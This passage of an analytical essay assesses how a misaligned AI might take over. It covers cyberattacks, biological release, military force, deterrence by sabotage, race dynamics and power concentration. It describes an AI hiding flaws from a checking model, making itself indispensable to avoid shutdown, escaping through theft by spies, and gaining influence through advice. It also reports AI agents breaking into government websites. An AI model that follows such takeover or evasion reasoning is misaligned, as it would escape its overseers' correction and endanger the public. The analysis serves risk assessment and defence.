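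The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to repair it. If defenders repair only a fraction *r* of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with A × (1 − *r*D/N). When *r* is below one half, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker until every flaw has been found. A defender who finds all 100 flaws but repairs only an eighth of them leaves about 88 for an attacker who also finds all 100.

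### Finding and repairing software flaws

Finding software flaws is no longer the hard part. The best AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, a test of this skill, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected defenders first instead of putting it on sale. The eleven launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

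According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older model had helped it find in an earlier version. But the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software struggled to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By then they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

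Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The count of 37,966 possible flaws includes every crash and every suspected flaw that no one had checked, so measuring repairs against it would make the repair rate look much worse.

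The security company VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, makes roughly this comparison in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), but counts only 217 repairs. The German trade site KIberblick explains the difference in *Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 also includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck also takes the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that others found and fixed the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself has listed twice.

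VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities, and rated six others as minor. Each false report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a repair.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

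Repairs go much faster when a company owns the code and pays people to maintain it. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its users repaired over 2,100 flaws with a weaker model than Mythos. That is about 700 a week, more than open-source maintainers had repaired in total by November, though many of these flaws may have been easier to fix. KIberblick adds that nobody outside companies like Microsoft and Cisco can count the flaws they quietly repair in their own products. The public figures therefore cover the software that is probably slowest to be repaired.

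Giving defenders the model first helps if they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and by convention users then have about 45 days to install the patch before the details become public. The total is about 59 days, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale by about three months. But an average taken in May could include only flaws already patched, and most of the reported flaws were still unpatched. Installing patches can also take years in hospitals and factories with old machines.

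In October Anthropic opened its scanning to any open-source project that asks for it and reorganised access to its strongest security models into three tiers. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. AI can also write patches, so this may change, but the repair data suggest that much open-source software is still at the stage where better tools help attackers.

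An AI that breaks into a network gains money, computing power and places to hide, as Sable did. These would help it take over, but people can often recover from a break-in by disconnecting machines and restoring backups.

### Why one biological release may be enough

A disease is harder to undo than a cyberattack. Once a pathogen is spreading from person to person, nobody can recall it, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. Defenders can copy a software patch to a billion computers in a day, but they have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine.

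If the number of infections starts at one and doubles every week, there are about 1,000 cases after ten weeks and a million after 20, and the disease reaches everyone on Earth in 33 weeks. The fastest new vaccine so far, against COVID-19, took about 48 weeks from the publication of the virus's genome to the first public vaccinations. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and survivors become immune. While cases are doubling weekly, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier would cut the number of cases at detection to a quarter. Defences that don't have to recognise the disease, such as the air filters Buterin recommends, can work from the first day.

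Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research. One condition for their result is that a defender who completely covers a weak point can block nearly any attack there. Software patches often provide this level of protection, but few medical defences do. Biological defence may therefore need several partial measures that together stop the disease from spreading.

The main obstacle for attackers is making the pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people without laboratory experience do this kind of work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Their tasks resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half of the novices had only the internet, and the other half also had leading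 AI models with some safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. A combined analysis estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

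The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, though, and these steps would make a real attack harder.

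The trial also studied people who ask an AI for help, while in a takeover story the AI is in charge. It could hire or deceive experienced biologists instead of relying on novices, and it might use laboratory robots. But an AI that can't do the physical work itself needs someone to carry out its instructions, and the novices often had trouble turning good advice into results. High AI test scores evidently didn't make beginners competent in the laboratory. In a post published by METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

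Most later results come from tasks done on a computer. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three such tasks. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA correctly in three experiments. The robot result is more relevant to an AI acting without skilled helpers, although assembling DNA is only a small part of making a pathogen.

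The AI company Reflection compared how well its new model and a Chinese one helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. The company's laboratory trials of stronger models are still at an early stage, so the best evidence on hands-on work still concerns models from 2025.

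Even a superintelligence might need to experiment before it had a reliable weapon. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that they consider AI models too complex for their makers to predict or control. Living things are at least as complex, so the review questions whether any intelligence could design them at will without slow trials. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could master biology in a week, but it is less reassuring about pathogens that already exist. Defenders would also need trials, since a vaccine designed in a day may not work.

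### Taking physical control

In October 2026 Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, challenged the idea that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, was responding to writers such as Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman, and to a LessWrong post about killer robots. He describes three ways in which an AI could defeat an army:

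- It could take over the weapons the army already has.
- It could build weapons of its own, in automated factories or with human help.
- It could persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces not to fight.

Most of Steckler's argument concerns existing weapons. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, most of which has no internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and power grid. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them.

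He also expects armies to change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and computers that helped control US nuclear weapons used 1970s floppy disks until 2019. He argues that an AI might overcome any one of the obstacles but is unlikely to overcome all of them, and that people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

In June, Cotra had given a reason to expect faster change. If one country's army runs on AI, others may have to adopt AI to defend themselves, much as the two delivery firms had to match each other. Wars have made armies change quickly before. The United States still had horse cavalry in the early 1940s, but it built roughly 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945. Steckler's examples are better evidence about peacetime than about an arms race.

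His point about multiplying obstacles also has a limit, because an AI clever enough to overcome the first obstacle is more likely to overcome the others. If it had a 50% chance at each of four obstacles, its chance of overcoming them all would be higher than the roughly 6% that independent chances would give. It also needs only one of the three routes to work. In *AI 2027* the AIs combine the routes, though only with more than a year of help from governments.

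More weapons on both sides would not necessarily favour an AI that attacked. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this holds in ground war as well as in software. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 1,000 attackers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it faces. If both sides have 2,000 soldiers, the defender posts 200 at each crossing. The attacker sends 1,000 to each of two crossings, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 through. If both sides have 5,000, the defender can post 500 at each crossing, which is enough to stop all 1,000 attackers who fit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may follow this pattern, but that missile defence probably doesn't.

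Steckler is persuasive about the next few years, because an AI can't capture weapons it can't reach. His case weakens with every system that an army automates. It also considers military force mostly in isolation from other threats, such as a disease that could infect helicopter pilots even if their aircraft were safe from hackers.

### Winning everywhere and losing once

An AI that wants lasting control has to succeed in several fields. It must keep people from shutting down its computers, overcome or win over their armies, and keep power stations and chip factories running afterwards. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning in each of software, biology and physical force. If the three outcomes are independent, the AI has less than a 1% chance of winning in all three, but defenders have a 49% chance of losing in at least one.

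Which of these figures matters depends on how much damage a single loss can do:

| Field | What slows defenders most | After a defeat in this field alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Repairing flaws and installing the patches | People can usually rebuild, but the AI may keep money and hidden copies |
| Biology | Detecting the disease, then making and delivering medicine | Huge numbers may die, but the AI still needs workers or robots |
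| Physical force | Replacing lost weapons and crews | People may lose control for good |

A single failure by defenders would be most dangerous in biology, where an AI could also do the most damage without being able to rule. A pathogen kills people but leaves computers intact, so it might appeal to a misaligned AI more than to a human attacker. But an AI that still depended on human engineers would lose its electricity if it killed them. Sable avoided this by weakening humanity slowly while robots took over the work. Until robots can do that work, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason not to kill everyone, though this would not deter an AI with nothing to lose.

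The three fields are also linked. Hacking could provide the money for a laboratory, and an epidemic could leave bases without crews. Each success would make the next more likely, so the AI's chance of winning in all three would be well above 1%. The links can also help defenders, because if people notice a break-in early and shut down the computers behind it, the other attacks may never start.

### Defenders who need the strongest AI

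All of this assumes that the defenders' AI is on their side. Cotra compares defenders' coming need for AI to the police's need for cars to catch criminals who have cars. Programmers already need AI to find flaws as fast as attackers do. She expects auditors to need it to detect subtle fraud, and ordinary people to need it to filter out propaganda that could persuade them of almost anything. If only the strongest AI is good enough for these jobs, people will have to trust the same system they may need protection from.

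A review in *Understanding AI* offers a way out of this dependence problem. A chess player can consult a copy of the opposing program, and people facing an AI attempting a takeover could likewise consult the second-best AI, which, according to the review, is likely to be only a few months behind. They could also train copies of the leading model to have different goals. This works if the gap is small and people can tell whether the retraining succeeded. If they can't, the copy may be as untrustworthy as the original.

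The second-best AI could also check the best one. Suppose the best AI finds 100 flaws in a program, reports 95 and keeps five secret for its own use. If the second-best AI has an 80% chance of finding each of those five, only one stays secret on average. But if the second-best AI can find only the 80 easiest flaws, and the best AI keeps the five hardest, all five stay secret. The program's owners might then feel safer because they have repaired 95 flaws.

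Some defences require less trust in AI than others. Engineers can measure how well an air filter works whichever AI designed it, and the filter would still work if that AI later rebelled. Doctors can test a vaccine in a clinical trial, though they may not have time for one. Programmers can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing the attack, but they can't tell whether the AI has left out other flaws. AI-controlled weapons require the most trust, because a system waiting for the right moment to rebel could pass every exercise until then.

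Using different AIs for different jobs reduces dependence on any one of them, which protects well against takeover, but it could make a single catastrophic failure more likely, especially in biology. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a defence fails only if the AI running it is misaligned. If one AI runs the defences in all three fields, there is a 10% chance that people lose everywhere at once. With three independent AIs, one per field, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance of losing in at least one field rises to 27%.

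## Whether governments and institutions would act in time

A government that stopped a dangerous AI project early enough would never have to defend its networks, hospitals or army against the resulting AI. It could order a company on its own territory to stop, but it would have to negotiate with, threaten or attack another country to stop a project there. Rivalry makes such opposition more likely by giving a rival a motive to watch the leader closely, but it also gives the rival a motive to hurry its own project.

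### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for putting the first motive to use is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others would disable the project. They would start by secretly hacking its training runs, then openly attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Every country knows that its own project is open to such attacks, so none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

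Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, not recommending attacks. They contrast it with two older ideas, in which a single country uses superintelligence to gain a monopoly on power, or a small group uses AI for a "pivotal act", such as melting all the world's advanced chips, so that nobody else can build a dangerous system. Both ideas require one country or group to get ahead of the rest, whereas deterrence requires only that those who fall behind can still do damage with the hackers and missiles they already have. It could therefore work even if no AI is aligned.

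*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, lists what a country needs to deter its rivals from a particular AI activity. The country has to set a red line for that activity, tell its rivals where the line is, and be able to detect when they cross it. It also needs the means to carry out its threat, and its rivals have to believe that it would.

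Dangerous AI development is harder to detect than nuclear weapons development was. Spies can find the very large data centre that a very large training run needs, but they can't see from outside that a company is running a better algorithm on chips it already owns. It may also be unclear whether a country has crossed an agreed limit. Suppose two countries agree that neither may let AI more than double the speed of its AI research. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could not have determined whether the company was over that limit, because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would know less, and its government would have to decide whether to attack based on that information.

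The means are also uncertain because the victim may learn to block later attacks. Suppose a project needs 12 more months of work, each successful attack sets it back by three months, and the attacker can manage one attack every four months. The project then makes only one month of progress every four months, so it needs about four years. But if the victim repairs the weakness after the first attack and no later attack works, the project finishes in 15 months. History suggests that victims learn. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by secretly changing their speed, and Iran replaced them.

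*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes that AI projects have to be secure enough to keep their models away from criminals and terrorists, yet insecure enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. A company that improved its security for good reasons could deprive those governments of covert options and leave them to choose between open attack and doing nothing. Weak security, however, could help an AI escape. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 escapes its developer's control by letting Chinese spies steal it.

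Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that leaders would go to war over a technology that many of them regard as science fiction. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over work that looks harmless. The precedents mostly support this doubt. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, when China had no nuclear weapons either, but they let it test a bomb in 1964.

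Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk a preventive war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are therefore less likely to start such a war, but also less likely to take precautions against a rogue AI at home.

If a country has a 70% chance of noticing a rival's bid, a 50% chance of deciding to act in time and a 60% chance of succeeding, it stops the bid 21% of the time. A 21% chance of being stopped might still make a cautious government hesitate to try, since it could lose its data centres and start a war. It does little to deter a government that thinks it is about to lose everything anyway.

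A rival's motive for sabotage is also the project's power, not its misalignment, so the rival has as much reason to wreck a careful project as a careless one, and perhaps more if the careful one is ahead. Foreign threats don't help a government that fails to notice what its own country's AI is doing, unless the foreigners notice first and tell it.

### A threat agreed in advance

In AI 2040's *Plan A*, the United States and China deliberately accept a threat to their computing centres as part of their deal not to race, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Because AI research is public, neither side has to rely on spies to learn roughly how far the other has got.

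| | Sabotage between rivals | AI 2040's plan |
|---|---|---|
| How a country notices | Spying and guesswork | Public research and checks on both sides |
| What sets off an attack | A bid for dominance, as the rival judges it | A breach of the deal |
| What has to happen first | Nothing; the threat may already exist | The two powers agree in 2029 |
| What could go wrong | A false alarm, or no alarm | No deal, or a secret project |

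The agreed version is less open to misunderstanding. A country that sees a new data centre can check what it is for, and a broken rule is easier to recognise than a bid for world domination. This version's great weakness is that it needs the deal, and AI 2040 says that its story is not a best guess about the future.

Both versions become harder to carry out as countries come to depend on AI. Destroying a data centre that only trains models would mostly hurt its owner, but destroying one that also runs hospitals and food deliveries could kill many people. The threat would then be more frightening, but a decent government would be less willing to carry it out. An AI planning a takeover would therefore have a reason to make itself useful in as many hospitals as possible.

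### How a race cuts safety work

Rivalry also affects the developers themselves. Rendall and colleagues argue that building powerful AI is faster and easier without worrying about safety, so anyone in a hurry will be tempted to skip the safety work. A race would also divert money from safety research, make companies and governments more secretive, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They cite *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, for the related worry that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints.

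An example much cruder than a full model shows how far this can go. Two developers are level in a race to build AI. Each can spend up to ten months on safety before it finishes its AI. Without safety work, the AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each month of work lowers that chance by five percentage points. The developer that does less safety work finishes first, and if they do the same amount, a coin toss decides. Each developer values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 80 and a disaster at 0.

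| Safety work by both | Risk of disaster | Value to each of staying level | Value of doing one month less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0% | 90 | 95 |
| 9 months | 5% | 85.5 | 90 |
| 5 months | 25% | 67.5 | 70 |
| 1 month | 45% | 49.5 | 50 |
| None | 50% | 45 | |

At every step, a developer does slightly better by cutting one more month of safety work, because it then wins for certain. The other developer follows, until neither does any safety work and the value of each one's position has fallen from 90 to 45. This happens even though neither is reckless and each thinks the other's victory is four-fifths as good as its own.

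The outcome changes completely if the two developers mind losing slightly less. If each values the other's safe victory at 90 or more, neither gains from making the first cut, and both do the full ten months of safety work. With five developers, however, even valuing a rival's victory at 92 would not prevent cutting, as it would with two, because each has only a one-in-five chance of winning if they stay level. They would stop at five months of safety work, with a 25% risk. A company that joins the race may help keep the leader in check, but it also gives every developer a reason to hurry.

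Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that one country should get well ahead so that it could spend part of its lead on safety. The example partly supports him. A developer that is six months ahead can do five months of safety work and still finish before a rival that does none, which halves the risk. But the developer has to be willing to do that work, and AI 2040 doesn't expect the winner of a race to slow down on its own. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then to be frightened into accepting American rules. The plan also requires an American government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of that in the present one.

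The example assumes that a month of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens, which supporters of racing would reject. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report their argument that researchers may need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, in order to learn how to align such models. Slowing everything down would then slow alignment research too. If this is right, the most valuable months come at the end, when the dangerous model exists and the developer is still deciding whether to use it. A developer with a rival close behind would also find it hardest to wait during those months.

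Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but they don't think any opponent is, and they point out that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They note that the United States has not acted consistently like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its highly capable H200 chips to China. They warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

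Joint safety research seems the easiest of the proposed remedies to achieve, because it could succeed even if every treaty failed. Whoever finished first would then know more about how to do so safely. In the example, if two developers shared their results and never duplicated each other's work, five months of work from each would equal ten months from one. Each could still be tempted to leave the work to the other, but that temptation would do the world less harm.

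### How institutions responded in 2026

The classic stories assume that nobody outside the laboratory reacts until it is too late. In June 2026, however, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. It already had these powers, so it did not have to wait for a new law on AI. But withdrawing a model from customers does not shut it down, and the company can still use it to speed up internal research.

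OpenAI paused training more than once during 2026. A developer is usually in the best position to pause quickly, since it can see what its models are doing and nobody has to persuade it to obey. Whether it will keep doing so depends partly on how far each pause sets it back. A two-week pause leaves a company about 9% behind where it would have been if ability is doubling every 3.6 months, and 27% behind if ability is doubling every month. Pauses therefore set a company back further as AI progress speeds up, which is when they are most likely to be needed.

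AI companies have also let outside evaluators work inside them. This helps because a government cannot respond to a problem it has never heard of. But an evaluator cannot stop a training run, and it may not be free to tell the public everything it finds. Anthropic, for instance, held back evidence from METR's report. Evaluators would probably notice trouble sooner than a regulator would, but the company, or a government that reads the report, would have to decide how to respond.

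The worst failures of 2026 were failures to notice intrusions by AI agents or to report them. An AI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only months later. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, in mid-2026. OpenAI did not notice at the time and confirmed the intrusions in late September.

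A three-month delay gave nobody a decisive advantage in these cases, where the agents were not trying to take over a country. But such a delay becomes more dangerous as AI improves. At the growth rates compared earlier, AI would become between 1.8 and eight times as capable in the three months before a government heard about an incident.

Three days after that confirmation, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to Görgen, the document recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can punish the companies. Görgen is a critic who calls the arrangement self-regulation turned into state policy, but the terms he describes do suggest that the incidents had led to very little outside enforcement. The same government had forced a company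 to withdraw two models three months earlier, so it seems to have been more unwilling than unable to set up a standing system of control.

Steckler counts on armies being slow to hand their weapons over to AI, but an organisation that takes decades to replace an aircraft may also take years to set up an office that watches for rogue AI. He thinks officials will probably dismiss dramatic takeover stories, and he recommends starting with nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in weapons, because many of the same measures would also help against a takeover. This seems sensible, partly because officials who have dealt with real break-ins will at least know whom to contact.

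### Who controls the power to stop an AI

An institution strong enough to stop the leading AI company could take over the company's AI instead. This possibility matters a great deal in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a set of estimates published in November in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI does what the people in charge of it intend, so it excludes takeovers by misaligned AI. It comes from a simple model and gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

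According to nonplus, presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in more than half of this risk. The most likely ways this could happen are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. The chance that company heads take over without a political leader as a partner is only about 8%, mainly because their own government could notice their growing power and has ways to stop them, of which the June export controls were a small example.

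Cotra is less sure that a government would stay in control. If AI sped up research enough, a company could withhold its best models and quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Linch, a reader of her essay, thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive could then decide whom the models obey and when companies may release them. That would remove the danger Cotra describes but create the one that nonplus rates higher.

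A head of government also starts much closer to takeover than a company does. Forethought's 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might hack military robots to take control of them, and could also use the AI to plan strategy, write propaganda and search the constitution for weaknesses. An ordinary coup needs many people to keep a secret and obey illegal orders, but a plotter with enough AI needs fewer of them.

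A misaligned AI could use the same opening without staging a coup. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence by giving politicians excellent advice. An AI in that position could report a competitor's AI as dangerous, perhaps truthfully, and let the government shut it down. nonplus's reason for rating a company takeover as fairly unlikely is weaker here, because a government may notice a company becoming too powerful more easily than it notices an adviser doing so.

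Whether a strong regulator makes people safer depends on how likely someone is to misuse it. Suppose the chance that a company's leaders seize control is 10% without a regulator and 2% with one, but there is a 5% chance that somebody uses the regulator itself to seize control. The regulator then lowers the total chance of a takeover from 10% to about 7%. If the chance of misuse were above about 8%, people would be safer without it.

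Dividing the power can improve these odds. Suppose two separate bodies can each order a dangerous project to stop, but nobody can take the project over unless both agree. If the same would-be ruler has a 20% chance of gaining control of each body, and the two risks are independent, that person has only a 4% chance of controlling both. However, they have a 36% chance of controlling at least one, which could then stop projects for bad reasons, such as getting rid of a competitor. If both bodies rely on advice from the same AI, and that AI is working for the would-be ruler or for itself, the chance of losing both could be close to 20% again.
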